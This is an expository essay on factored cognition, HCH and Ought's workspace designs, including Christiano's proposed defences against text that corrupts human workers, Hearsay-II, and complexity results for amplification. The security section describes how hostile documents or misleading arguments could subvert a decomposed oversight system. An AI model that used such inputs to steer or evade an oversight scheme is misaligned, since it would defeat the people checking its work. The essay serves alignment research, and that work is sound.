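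The first expression, (λx.x)(λy.y), applies the identity function to itself, so the result is λy.y. The second, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), uses a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so the result is λw.w. After these two examples, the program could evaluate every later expression without human help, including exponentiation with numbers represented as functions, and expressions whose evaluation never ends.

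Two examples are enough because the language is so small. Every expression is a variable, a function, or one expression applied to another, and the next step depends only on which of these it is. The second example probably matters because the evaluator must look past the most recent variable, y, to find the value of x. Everything else stays behind pointers, so the contexts in a long computation match those in the short ones.

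Affable could also export the cached actions as fairly readable Haskell code, which Elkins read to check that the program had learned the correct behaviour. A person who answers questions in this way is in effect writing a program that other people can inspect. The result doesn't show that people can find similarly compact procedures for judging a character's motives. Elkins already knew the algorithm, and the search through the novel still needed 300 human judgments per question.

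### Protection against harmful text

Christiano's defence against attacks relies on no worker reading enough to be corrupted. Workers must therefore be able to handle a text without reading it, which pointers make possible.

Christiano imagines a worker A who fails badly after reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, A receives a document containing this phrase only as a pointer to a list of characters. Workers split the list into words, and each word stays with a copy of A who has read only that word and can answer questions about it. Other workers use pointers to represent the sentence as "[x] has property [y]", where [y] means lacking property [z], and [z] means currently doing [w]. The system can then use the sentence without anyone having read the phrase. A worker might still write the phrase by accident, so Christiano suggests that workers vary their wording at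 random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force any particular sentence.

Misleading arguments are harder to handle because somebody eventually has to judge them. Christiano hoped to split up this judgment too, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] and then reviewing the sequence of steps. He acknowledged that a bad argument might survive every level of review.

*Universality and security amplification* gives a rough mathematical reason to expect that splitting makes questions safer. Let *µ*(*Q*) be the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random would produce the question *Q*. Christiano defines its complexity as *k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*), so rarer questions are more complex. He also assumes that half the time, the person makes up some other question and then picks one of its *N* subquestions at random. A subquestion *Q*′ then has a probability of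 at least

*µ*(*Q*′) ≥ (1/2*N*) Σ *µ*(*Qᵢ*),

where the sum covers every question *Qᵢ* that could lead to *Q*′. The subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if that question accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum. For *N* = 16, the threshold is 1/32, so the subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its source.

Pointers make it easy to ask a question that could have come from many larger ones. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about whether [a] caused the Great Depression, whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or thousands of others. If the worker had to name the event, far fewer questions could have led to it. Christiano didn't think this was the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

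Testing the simplest questions could also be quicker than checking every one. Christiano guessed that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, ten people working full time, each writing a question every 30 seconds, could match a test of 100 million random questions in 18 days to five years.

Christiano later wrote that the general approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution alone clearly could not provide this kind of security. A group of workers can also go wrong even when each one behaves well. If one worker answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour best fits the answer, the system pursues a fixed guess about the user's wishes, although neither step looks dangerous. Because the design can run any algorithm, a hostile document might also act as a set of instructions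 that workers carry out one harmless step at a time.

The protection also conflicts with the solution to the novel. The worker who recognised the forgery had about 900 words in front of her, whereas the set of 10⁸ inputs that Christiano considered probably safe corresponds to messages of about ten words. To get the full protection, she would have to establish the forgery without reading any of the three pages herself. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds, a system that began with a French speaker might know no French and only recommend a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable if the system learned to use dictionaries and human experts well, but it was an open question whether such limited workers could still solve arbitrarily hard problems. Ought expected the best message size to be at least slightly larger than the one or two sentences in its examples.

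### What the design costs

A locked pointer conveys only what the sender wrote around it, so workers have to know what to open. In the novel, the search for signatures succeeded because the worker wondered whether the signature was genuine. If she had accepted the father's debt as the explanation, she would not have opened page 12, and her answer would have been as wrong as the answer-only tree's.

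Ought proposed asking for a method first. A worker asks, "What approach should we take to problem #1?", receives a pointer, #2, to an approach, and then asks for the result of applying #2 to #1. A larger budget for the first question may produce a much better approach. But the workers who choose the approach have as little time and as narrow a view as every other worker.

The difficulty is greatest where people normally learn slowly, as in Christiano's example of the textbook on general relativity. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to replace a student's intuition with explicit structures of pointers that represent what every relevant statement means. Ought admitted that this resembles the early approach to AI based on hand-written symbols and rules, which failed. The main advantage it saw was that its own procedures could require an exponential amount of work, since a trained model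 would eventually replace them.

Human workers cause another problem, because nobody can save a person's state and resume from it repeatedly. Ought's solution is to treat the written workspace as the worker's state. When a follow-up question goes to an earlier worker, a different person reads that worker's record and replies in her place. Any thoughts the first worker didn't write down are lost. If she sensed that the brother was nervous at dinner but wrote only "he copies the father's signature", her replacement has to reopen page 12 to say anything about his mood. Language models fit Christiano's assumption better, since a program can store the text a model has read and continue from the same point any number of times.

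Data that never changes is also harder to use when the outside world changes. Ought thought that workers could treat Wikipedia as fixed if it changes slowly compared with the time a problem takes. A conversation with a user is different, because two workers cannot both send the next message. Ought suggested a special pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it on loses it, and sending a message uses it up and returns a new one, so only one worker at a time can speak to the user. Alternatively, the system can put the transcript behind an ordinary pointer and ask what to say next, but then it has to run the whole computation again for every message.

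The same rule makes it awkward to fix a badly worded question after it has produced a large tree of work. A worker can only ask a new question and attach a pointer to the old tree, hoping others will reuse what is still valid. Ought left open whether this could replace real editing, and wrote that if it could not, the case for allowing edits would be worth reconsidering.

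## The case for workspaces that stay open and can be edited

In the system Ought considered most practical, workers can change earlier work. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* presents this system as a best guess at a design that could solve hard tasks through many short contributions. The system keeps the pointers and caching of the immutable-pointer design and adds edits and persistence. Edits let a worker rewrite or delete what a workspace contains. Persistence keeps a workspace open after it has replied, so later workers can still change the notes, the subquestions and the reply.

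### Why a question tree asks so much of each worker

Ought based the change on its experience with the alternative. Its proposal says that answering questions recursively is hard if nobody can return to earlier work, because so much depends on single decisions. If the top worker misjudges the replies she receives, the final answer is wrong even if the rest of the tree was good. A mistake lower down also gets through if the worker who uses the reply isn't careful enough to catch it.

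A worker can try to limit her responsibility by delegating almost all of the task. But then she has to decide how to split it, and she may get that wrong. In the answer-only run through the novel, every page reader gave a reasonable reply, yet the result was wrong because the wording of the question had ruled out the clue.

Making a workspace editable helps somewhat, because each worker has to get only one small change right and the next can improve on it. But this ends once someone sends the reply, because the caller moves on and any mistakes left in the workspace become permanent. If the workspace stays open, workers can keep correcting it after the reply.

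Ought chose the remaining parts for convenience. It preferred recursion to a plain chain of workers because a tree can easily simulate a chain, but the reverse is hard. Workers need pointers to handle books and to build large structures of their own, and pointers also make it easy to save labour by caching.

### Edits, stale marks and budgets

Ought illustrates edits with the question "How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?" The workspace has two slots, called registers A and B, and each holds a subquestion and its answer. A worker who asks a new question chooses which register the result will overwrite. In the example, she chooses A.

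| Register | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | What is the volume of a dime? 0.34 cubic centimetres | Apply each approach in #2 to the task. #3, a list of 5 results |
| B | What are some ways to approach the task? #2, a list of 5 approaches | Unchanged |

The workspace stays the same size, but it no longer contains the volume of a dime. Without edits, the worker would have added the new subquestion below the old ones, and the workspace would have grown.

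Alternatively, workers could freely edit the body of the workspace as ordinary text. Ought leaned towards this for its proposal, using a simple markup language. Software could label every paragraph, list item and link, so that workers could refer to any of them in a question without copying it out. Ought also considered outlines, computational notebooks and even a full desktop environment. In every case, the part a worker can see has to stay within a fixed size.

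A new workspace starts with an empty body and the reply "I don't know". The system then shows it to one worker after another, and each makes a small improvement or passes. Ought's example question is "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" Suppose, with made-up figures, that the first worker adds two subquestions, about the number of households and the cars per household. The replies are 130 million and 1.2, so a later worker multiplies them and replaces "I don't know" with 156 million.

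Another worker then points out that most people would count vans and pickup trucks, and rewrites the second subquestion to include them. The system copies the new wording into the workspace that answered the subquestion and marks that workspace stale. The next worker there changes the reply from 1.2 to 1.9. The system copies the new reply into the parent workspace and marks the parent stale, and somebody there changes the answer to 247 million. Stale marks therefore travel down the tree when a question changes and up when a reply changes.

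An editable workspace remains the same workspace when its question changes, so its notes stay in place and the next worker keeps whatever still applies. Under the immutable-pointer design, a reworded question starts a new workspace with an empty body.

A stale mark prompts a worker to look again but leaves her to decide whether to change her conclusion. This partly answers Christiano's objection that editing requires conventions about shared data that no simple rule can supply. A worker who edits a reply affects other workspaces only through the links between questions and answers, and somebody reviews the effect at each link. The objection still applies inside a workspace, where a worker may delete a note that a later worker needs.

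Budgets also become more flexible. In the schemes without persistence, a worker sets a ceiling for each subquestion before seeing any work on it. In Ought's tentative version for persistent workspaces, she starts with a small budget and adds to it later. She might give the household question 3 calls out of 50, find the reply vague, and add 10 more. The increase marks that workspace stale so someone can use the extra calls. The workspace can return any calls it doesn't need.

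### The novel with a shared list

For the 300-page novel, the first worker might ask for a list of the characters and what they do. The list has one line per character, and each line links to a longer entry with its own workspace. Those entries are built from workspaces that each cover three pages. Suppose that after the first round, the father's entry shows that he signed for a large loan on page 150, and the main character's entry shows that she burned the lender's letter on page 280. The brother appears only as a guest at the family dinner. The answer in the top workspace is that she burned the letter to hide her father's debt.

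The work then continues as follows:

1. The system shows the father's entry to a worker who had no part in the first answer. She wonders whether he really signed for the loan. The questions to the page workspaces had asked only what the father does there, and she adds "and does anyone handle or copy his signature?"
2. The edit marks those page workspaces stale. The worker who gets pages 10 to 12 reopens them and adds to the reply that the son imitated his father's signature at dinner.
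3. The new reply marks the father's entry stale. The next worker there changes "signed for a large loan" to "a loan carries his signature, which his son can imitate".
4. The correction reaches the list and then marks the top workspace stale. A worker there opens pages 12, 150 and 280 and replaces the reply with the forgery.

With immutable pointers, the worker at the top had to think of the signature herself, in the few minutes she had. In the editable version, anyone who visits the father's entry at any time can raise the doubt. The correction also remains after the original question is answered, so if a reader later asks why the brother left home, the workers start from a list that already mentions his talent for forgery.

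The process still depends on somebody becoming suspicious. If every worker who sees the father's entry accepts it, the first answer stands, as it would in the other two designs. A bad correction also spreads through the same links as a good one. If, before anyone had compared the three pages, the worker in step 3 had written that the son forged the signature, everyone who used the list would have taken her guess as fact.

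If the page workers need the list to understand their pages, each correction to it changes the questions that 100 workspaces depend on and marks all of those workspaces stale. Their new replies may change the list again. The tree stops changing only if the corrections get smaller, and two workers who disagree about an entry could change it back and forth without end.

### Understanding that takes longer than one worker has

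Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives an example of a question that a worker can't answer in 15 minutes: "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" A worker who has never heard of that branch of physics wouldn't have time to learn it. Copies of her can't simply teach her, since each also has only 15 minutes and knows just as little physics.

If no worker lasts long enough to understand the subject, any understanding the system gains has to be kept in writing that outlasts the workers. This is the main argument for a lasting record, and Alex Zhu makes the same point with the image of an ant colony that has a shared memory. The simplest record is a chain of notes. Ought writes a chain of three workers as H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init"))). The innermost worker receives the problem *x* and a blank first answer, and is told that two calls remain. Each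 later worker receives what the previous one wrote. Ought explored a similar arrangement with real people in a relay experiment with programming puzzles.

A chain works only while each worker can read the notes and add to them in the time available. Notes on field theory would soon become too long. In a network of workspaces, each concept can have its own workspace, and a worker opens only the ones she needs. Early explanations are often wrong in ways that become clear only later. A worker who discovers that the definition of a symmetry was too narrow can correct it in place, and others can then follow stale marks to the explanations that relied on the old definition.

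The argument shows that the system needs a record but not that the record has to be editable. Workers with immutable pointers can also write a better definition and pass on a pointer to it. An editable record also gives workers a fixed place to find the current version and warns those who used the old one. In a subject with hundreds of connected ideas, that could save a lot of searching.

Either kind of record can take a reader too long to understand. A perfect page on broken supersymmetry may still take more than 15 minutes to understand if it builds on ten other pages. Christiano's example of people who write a textbook on general relativity in one-day shifts has the same problem. They can improve the text by revising it, but the next worker still arrives without any training.

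### Hearsay-II and the problem of control

Researchers tried shared workspaces long before HCH. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program that answered spoken requests about a collection of computer science abstracts. The survey *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* calls it the first blackboard system and notes that many later ones were organised similarly.

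Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs that each dealt with one aspect of speech, such as syllables, words or grammar. They communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard, where any program could add a guess or modify an existing one. Each guess had a credibility rating, which the system recalculated after every change. When a guess changed, the change passed to every larger guess that contained it, much as a changed reply moves up a tree of workspaces.

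Erman and colleagues traced how the system understood the request "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The first pass proposed 90 words, and only four were right. It missed "any" and "Feigenbaum". But the system had a promising guess for the end of the sentence, "and Feldman", so a grammar program listed 100 words that could come before it. Another program compared them with the sound and rejected 76. "Feigenbaum" was the best of the rest. The clue had been in the recording from the start, but the system could recognise it only after it had understood a different part of the sentence. The dinner on page 12 of the novel poses the same kind of problem.

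A rival system, HWIM, worked more like a tree of calls, in which one program called another directly and passed along the data it judged relevant. On a blackboard, a program can use a result without knowing which program produced it, and the producer doesn't have to know which program will need it. This is the strongest argument for a shared record, because the worker with page 12 can't know who will need the dinner scene.

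The drawback is that a blackboard has no caller to choose the next step, as a tree of calls does. Dozens of programs may be ready to act at any moment, and most of their guesses will be wrong. Hearsay-II therefore had a scheduler, which estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one. The estimate depended on the ratings of the guesses that had triggered the action, the changes the action was likely to make, and how long the best guesses had gone without becoming part of something larger.

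The order of work made a large difference. Erman and colleagues compared the scheduler with a version that ran every waiting program in each round. The system got at least one word wrong in 29% of the test sentences with the scheduler and 48% without it, and the scheduler cut processing time by more than half. In another test, the error rate was 33% when the system started from its most reliable word sequences anywhere in the sentence and 53% when it worked from left to right.

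Scheduling helped only where the ratings were reliable. The team first used the same flexible approach for sounds, syllables and single words, and found it harmful. The first guesses at words included only about 75% of the words spoken, and the correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average among about 20 competitors. The team went back to a fixed order for these early stages and let the scheduler choose only after the system had assembled sequences of words. A network of workspaces would face the same difficulty, because a stale mark shows that a workspace needs attention but not how much the answer depends on it.

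Hearsay-II also did worse than a system without a blackboard. HARPY, from the same university, combined most of its knowledge in advance into one large network of possible sentences, then searched for the path that best matched the sound. On the same tasks and test data, it misunderstood 5% of sentences against 9% for Hearsay-II, with about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues attributed this partly to better rules about how words run together and to more tuning. They also thought HARPY gained from searching more widely, which made it less likely to discard the right answer early.

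They concluded that a blackboard is worth using while nobody knows a good procedure for the task. Once somebody finds one, it is faster to build the procedure in directly. Distillation similarly replaces slow consultation with a model that has learned the results. There was also a limit to how much the programs could usefully share. Most kept their intermediate work in private formats, and attempts to move it onto the blackboard either failed or slowed the system intolerably.

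These results come from hand-written programs and a vocabulary of 1,011 words, so they don't indicate how well people would edit one another's notes. They do show that control was a hard problem in its own right. *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (Hayes-Roth, 1985) devoted 71 pages to it, and a 1994 survey from the University of Massachusetts still compared several schemes for it.

### What Ought left unsettled

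Scheduling is just as important in Ought's proposal. Each worker sees only one workspace and can't judge which one most needs work, so a program has to choose. Ought suggested that cycling through all the workspaces repeatedly might be enough in theory to reach good answers eventually. That holds only if workers improve a workspace more often than they damage it. In practice, Ought expected the choice of workspace to have a large effect on efficiency, but it didn't propose a method for making it.

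Caching makes the simple loop less useful than it seems. If a worker looks at a workspace and passes, the cache repeats her decision, so a second person who might have spotted a mistake never sees the workspace unless it has changed. To get a fresh opinion, the system would have to ignore the cache from time to time and do the extra work.

Edits also leave each worker with less history. In the bathtub example, the next worker doesn't see that a dime has a volume of 0.34 cubic centimetres, which one person working alone would remember. She may look it up again, or put back an error that somebody removed. In response, Ought stopped trying to imitate one person who takes several steps in 15 minutes of thinking, and gave each worker the full 15 minutes to choose a single change. The system could also keep old versions behind a pointer, as Patchwork does, but then a worker has to spend some of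 her time reading them.

Ought was least sure about budgets. It called its own scheme a guess and said that even the parts it had worked out might be wrong. It also admitted that edits to free text will be harder for software to imitate than operations on registers, and chose to ignore this at first to build something that worked well for people. A model can still be trained on such a system if each visit consists of one change. The program can record the workspace as the input and the edit as the target, so the model can learn to make corrections as well as give replies.

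Ought left out one feature of the immutable-pointer design, follow-up questions to earlier workers, because a caller can edit the original question instead and because tracking what depends on a long conversation would be awkward. It postponed another, meta-execution, in which workers decide on each step by asking a further round of questions about pointers. Meta-execution would take a lot of extra human work before it automated anything, and Ought thought little would be lost by adding it once the basic system worked.

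Ought planned to let workers inspect the whole computation. A command called "reflect" would return a pointer to the entire tree of workspaces, and a worker could then ask how the tree had used its budget or whether it had carried out a very large search. The command was meant to help with failures in which every worker acts sensibly but the overall result is still wrong. But workers would have to examine the tree in small pieces, which takes a large computation. Ought didn't know whether a tree could grow big enough to inspect itself before the lack of inspection caused it to go wrong.

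### A changing outside world

Workers who can edit old work still need a way to deal with someone outside the system, such as a user who wants advice on how to invest $100,000. The advice depends on the user's circumstances, so the system has to ask questions. Ought's two methods for such conversations are to use a pointer that nobody can copy and to run the computation afresh for every message.

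Ought calls the uncopyable pointer a resource pointer. Suppose the first worker holds &1, which stands for the user at the start of the conversation, and passes it to a subcall. The subcall uses up &1 by asking when the user will need the money, and it receives the answer, "in three years", with a new pointer, &2. The first worker can write to the user again only if the subcall returns &2 to her. The drawback is that other branches with questions for the user have to wait.

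Fresh runs keep the user outside the computation. A program sends the user the message from one run, adds the user's reply to the transcript, and starts the same task again. The task can also include a pointer to a stored state, which the system updates each time to carry plans from one message to the next. The transcript is fixed within each run, and workers can treat it like any other text.

Ought chose this method for its proposal because persistent workspaces reduce the work of starting again. The system records which workspaces relied on the transcript and, when a new message arrives, marks only those as stale. If the user writes "in three years", the workspace for comparing shares with savings accounts has to be revisited, but the one for comparing the fees of two funds does not. Ought noted that this resembles self-adjusting computation, in which a program tracks what each result depends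 on and recalculates only the results that a new input affects.

The saving depends on how many workers open the transcript. If they all read it for context first, every new message makes the whole tree stale. The workers who compare funds must therefore receive a narrow question and answer it without opening the transcript.

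## What shared data adds in computing power and in saved work

So far, the arguments for pointers and for editing have been about what workers can understand and how easily designers can instruct them. The theory of computation can also be used to compare the designs by which problems each could solve if every worker did her part perfectly, and how many calls that would take. Pointers to fixed data make a large difference by this measure. Letting workers edit the data doesn't allow them to solve any more problems, but it saves a modest amount of work.

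### Complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems, here yes-or-no problems, that a computer can solve within a certain limit on time or memory. Theorists write the limit as a formula in *n*, the length of the input, because they care about how fast the time or memory needed grows as inputs get longer. The table lists the four classes that matter here, and each contains the ones above it.

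| Class | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The number of steps grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | Is this list in order? |
| PSPACE | The memory grows like a fixed power of *n*, and the time may be much longer | Is a long statement of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z* ..." true? |
| EXP | The number of steps grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does | Can the player to move win this position in Go, on a board of any size? |
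| R | None, but the program must always stop with the right answer | Any yes-or-no problem that some program can settle |

The gap between P and EXP is wide even for short inputs. If *n* is 50, *n*² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. Theorists have proved that EXP contains problems outside P, and they widely believe that it also contains problems outside PSPACE. Some questions are outside even R, since no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

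Proofs about these classes often use a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a current state from a short list. At each step, it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

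Suppose a tape holds nine 1s and the machine has to decide whether that number is even. It starts in the state "even". Whenever it reads a 1, it switches between "even" and "odd" and moves one square to the right. When it reaches a blank square, it stops and accepts only if its state is "even". With nine 1s, it takes ten steps and rejects.

### What it means to access a class

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger replaces the human worker with an idealised one who can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. She can question a model that may be as powerful as the proof requires, and each question takes her only the time to write it and read the reply. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in that class, the worker has a strategy that makes every perfectly trained model answer correctly.

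In iterated amplification, training penalises the model *M* whenever its answer to a question *q* differs from the answer the worker *H* would give with *M*'s help. A perfectly trained model is one that incurs no penalty, so it satisfies *M*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *M*) for every *q*. This equation also defines HCH, so the model gives the answers that the whole tree would give.

The worker trusts the final answer because she knows that the model is optimal, so she doesn't have to be able to check it. The analysis depends heavily on this assumption. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis for debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Debate reaches PSPACE if both sides play perfectly, but only NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, if it is limited to problems whose answers the judge could verify.

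Hubinger's results are also lower bounds. Each one proves that a proposal can solve at least the problems in a class and leaves open whether it can solve more.

### Writing out the whole tape

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. For any problem in the class, some Turing machine solves it with a limited amount of tape, and the workers run that machine one step at a time. They follow two rules:

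1. A worker who receives only the original problem asks about the machine's starting state and tape, and passes on the reply.
2. A worker who receives a state, the symbol under the head, and the text of the tape on either side carries out one step. If the machine stops, she replies "accept" or "reject". Otherwise she asks about the new state and tape, and passes on the reply.

In the example with nine 1s, the first question about the tape reads "state even, symbol 1, nothing to the left, 11111111 to the right". The next reads "state odd, symbol 1, 1 to the left, 1111111 to the right". The tenth worker finds a blank square in the state "odd" and replies "reject", and the others pass this back up the chain. Each worker only looks up one line in a table and copies out the tape. The copying stays within her time limit because a machine for a PSPACE problem never uses more tape than a fixed power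 of *n*.

Every question concerns a machine that is one step closer to stopping, so the chain of questions ends. Christiano conceded that HCH's definition describes a single system only if this condition holds. If the machine ran forever, a model that answered "accept" throughout the endless chain would satisfy *M*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *M*), and so would one that always answered "reject". The method therefore works only for machines that are certain to stop.

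### Asking about one square at a time

A machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps may fill 2ⁿ squares of tape, too many for any worker to copy out. In a follow-up post on 22 July 2020, Hubinger showed that weak HCH can still solve the problems such a machine can, if each question a worker asks is about one square at one step. These questions stay short because even a step number in the trillions has only 13 to 15 digits.

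The workers use two forms of question. "Step *i*" asks for the machine's state after *i* steps and the symbol under its head. "Step *i*, offset *j*" asks for the symbol *j* squares to the right of the head at that moment, or to the left if *j* is negative. The workers answer them as follows:

- **The original problem.** The worker calculates a step by which the machine must have stopped, and asks for the state at that step. A machine that has stopped stays in its final state.
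- **Step 0.** The worker answers from the machine's starting position.
- **Step *i*.** She asks about step *i* − 1, and about offsets −1 and 1 at that step. The old state and symbol tell her what the machine did next, and one of the three squares is now under the head.
- **Step *i*, offset *j*.** She asks about step *i* − 1 to find out how far the head moved. If it moved by *h*, the square was at offset *j* + *h* before the move, so she asks about that offset at step *i* − 1.

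If *j* + *h* is 0, the square is the one the head has just left, and the machine may have written a new symbol there. Hubinger's rule, taken literally, returns the old symbol. This error is easy to correct because the worker already knows the old state and symbol and can look up what the machine wrote.

Every question is short, and no worker asks more than three. The method works for any machine that stops within an exponential number of steps, so weak HCH accesses EXP.

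### Passing the tape by pointer

Strong HCH can return to the simpler strategy, in which each worker carries out one step and passes on the tape. Workers now pass pointers instead of text, so the tape can be any length while each worker reads only the squares next to the head. They can therefore run any Turing machine that always halts, which gives strong HCH access to R.

Hubinger describes the tape as a doubly linked list, with pointers from every square to both neighbours. Workers can't build such a list if pointed-to data never changes. Whoever creates the first of two neighbouring squares cannot yet point to the second, and nobody may add that pointer later. Pippenger (1995) makes the same observation about the programming language Lisp in *Pure versus Impure Lisp*. Without edits, a pointer can lead only to something older, so pointers can never form a loop.

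Two one-way lists solve the problem. *In search of the lost vector* (Leroy 2023), a lecture on data structures that never change, keeps the symbol under the head separate and puts the squares to its left in one list and the squares to its right in the other. Both lists start with the square nearest the head.

After three steps of the even-or-odd machine, the left list holds three 1s, the symbol under the head is a 1, and the right list holds five more. To move right, a worker creates a new item that contains the current symbol and a pointer to the old left list. She then opens the first item of the right list, which gives her the next symbol and a pointer to the remaining four. Both old lists stay unchanged. A move in either direction takes the same small amount of work however long the tape is, so strong HCH can reach R without letting anyone edit existing data.

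### Counting the calls

A complexity class doesn't show how many calls a design makes to reach an answer. Designs already differ greatly in call count for a machine that runs for ten steps. The counts below exclude the call that receives the original problem.

If workers pass on the whole tape, either as text or by pointer, each step takes one call, which makes ten. Asking about single squares takes far more. Let *A*(*i*) be the largest number of calls that a "step *i*" question can cause, including the call that answers it, and let *B*(*i*) be the same for a "step *i*, offset *j*" question. Hubinger's rules give

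*A*(*i*) = 1 + *A*(*i* − 1) + 2*B*(*i* − 1)

*B*(*i*) = 1 + *A*(*i* − 1) + *B*(*i* − 1)

with *A*(0) = *B*(0) = 1. The values of *A* then run 1, 4, 11, 28, 69, 168, 407, 984, 2,377, 5,740, and *A*(10) is 13,859. Each extra step multiplies the total by about 2.4, so 20 steps can take some 93 million calls.

A machine whose head never moves reaches this maximum. The even-or-odd machine needs 7,214 calls, because its head keeps moving onto squares that other workers ask about. Workers can also save calls by first finding out which way the head moved, since they then need to ask about at most one of the two neighbouring squares. That lowers the maximum to 2,047, but it still doubles with every step.

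Most of these calls repeat earlier ones. At step *i* of a ten-step run, workers can ask only about squares within 10 − *i* places of the head, which allows 2(10 − *i*) + 1 different questions. Steps 0 to 10 together allow 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 21 = 121 questions, so with caching, people have to answer at most that many. The even-or-odd machine needs only 76, because its head follows a single path.

| Strategy | What each question contains, besides the problem | Calls for 10 steps | Calls for 1,024 steps |
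|---|---|---|---|
| Single squares | A step number and an offset | At most 13,859 | At most about 2 × 10³⁹² |
| Single squares with caching | A step number and an offset | At most 121 | At most 1,050,625 |
| Whole tape as text | A state and every square in use | 10 | 1,024 |
| Tape by pointer | A state, a symbol and two pointers | 10 | 1,024 |

The answer-only tree is as efficient as the pointer design while the tape fits into a question. A model that can read a long document can therefore pass on a record of moderate size as plain text with little loss of efficiency. Once the record is too long to fit, the answer-only tree needs separate questions about its parts. Caching removes nearly all the repetition, but the number of questions can still grow with the square of the running time. Only pointers allow both short messages and one call per step.

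### Language models with a limited context

Hubinger assumed that the workers were capable enough. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves similar results for an idealised language model that can read at most *S* tokens at once, including the original problem. The model can call a fresh copy of itself with a question, and the copy returns only an answer, so the system is an answer-only tree. While a copy works, its caller's context can sit in ordinary storage, so only the active context has to fit into the model's window.

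The results depend on how the model uses its context:

| How the model works | What it can solve with context *S* | If *S* is a fixed power of *n* |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous context | Problems that take about *S* steps, and none that take much more than *S*² | P |
| One context that the model summarises whenever it fills up | Problems that need about *S* squares of memory | PSPACE |
| Calls within calls, to any depth | Problems that take up to 2ᴼ⁽ˢ⁾ steps | EXP |

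The expression 2ᴼ⁽ˢ⁾ means 2 to the power of some constant times *S*. If the depth of the calls has a fixed limit, the model does no better than one that summarises. The advantage over a continuous context without summaries is certain, because EXP contains problems outside P. The advantage over summaries depends on EXP being larger than PSPACE, which is widely believed but not proven.

One proof by Yang and colleagues closely resembles Hubinger's. Workers ask for the machine's state, the position of its head or the contents of one numbered square at a given time, and each question needs only the problem and a few numbers. The other proof recasts the problem as a two-player game, which is possible for any problem that a machine can solve in exponential time. A worker receives a position and asks whether the first player wins from each of the two positions that can follow. If it is the first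 player's turn, one winning reply is enough, but if it is the opponent's turn, both must be wins.

The paper adds a proof that one small, fixed transformer, the kind of network behind language models, could carry out every worker's part. The tasks are simple ones, such as subtracting 1 from a step number or finding the latest symbol written on a square. The proof establishes that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training would find them. (The paper's experiments on logic puzzles and small Go boards address that question.)

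The theorems limit the length of a context but not the amount of work. A simulation of *T* steps may suspend a chain of nested callers whose length is proportional to *T*. In the construction based on questions about states and squares, the number of calls can grow like 4ᵀ. Since *T* may be exponential in *S*, the number of calls can be doubly exponential in *S*. Yang and colleagues point out that caching would make it singly exponential, although their basic model has no cache.

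The theorems also assume that *S* is at least as large as *n*, so every worker can read the whole problem. They therefore don't cover the 300-page novel, where each worker can read only three pages. Yang and colleagues explain that recursion doesn't help a model find a passage in a long document unless the passage is in its context or the model can retrieve it some other way.

### Memory that outlives a call

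Yang and colleagues then consider more elaborate systems. They define a "recursive agentic system" as one or more control programs that can consult language models and tools and start new runs of themselves. If each run holds at most *L* symbols and the tools are not too powerful, such a system can solve only problems that take at most 2ᴼ⁽ᴸ⁾ steps. The simple model with calls and returns already reaches this limit, so the paper describes it as optimal among such systems.

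This also establishes the upper limit on the answer-only tree's power that Hubinger's proof left open. If every context stays within a fixed power of the length of the original problem, the tree can solve exactly the problems in EXP. The context limit has to depend on the original problem because, if a worker's time grew with the length of her own question, she could pass on a question twice as long, and after enough calls the workers could write out a tape of any length.

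The class that Yang and colleagues call optimal excludes memory that outlives a call. A run receives a string and returns a string, and its notes count towards *L* and disappear when it returns. Tools and fresh runs are both pure functions, so a tool could be a finished encyclopaedia but not a notebook that workers keep updating.

This leaves out both editable workspaces and the immutable-pointer design. The encyclopaedia could be reached through fixed pointers, but workers in strong HCH also need pointers to texts they write along the way. Such a pointer is useful only if something keeps the text after its writer has gone. Yang and colleagues mention systems that write to external storage and read it back later as one way to cope with limited contexts, but their formal class doesn't cover such systems.

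Lasting memory removes the limit on what the system can compute, even without recursion. Suppose a file of unlimited length serves as the tape. One worker after another reads the machine's state and the symbol under the head, writes the new ones and moves a marker by one square. The workers can run any Turing machine this way, and therefore solve every problem in R. The optimality result of Yang and colleagues applies only to systems whose calls leave nothing behind except their answers, not to a team of agents that works on a shared set of files.

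### What editing adds

Workers with immutable pointers can already solve every problem in R, so letting them edit data cannot make more problems solvable. Editing might still save work, and Pippenger studied how much. He compared "pure" Lisp, in which a program can create new data but never change what exists, with "impure" Lisp, in which it can do both. If inputs and outputs are plain sequences of symbols, the two can compute the same things. Impure Lisp can also build structures that loop back on themselves, but this matters only when such a structure is the desired output.

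A pure program can imitate an impure one by storing the impure program's memory in a balanced tree. It reads an item by following pointers down from the top. It changes an item by writing a new copy of the item and of every branching point on the path to it, and reusing the rest of the tree. With a million items, the path has about 20 branching points. In general, a pure program can do in about *n* log *n* steps what an impure one does in *n*.

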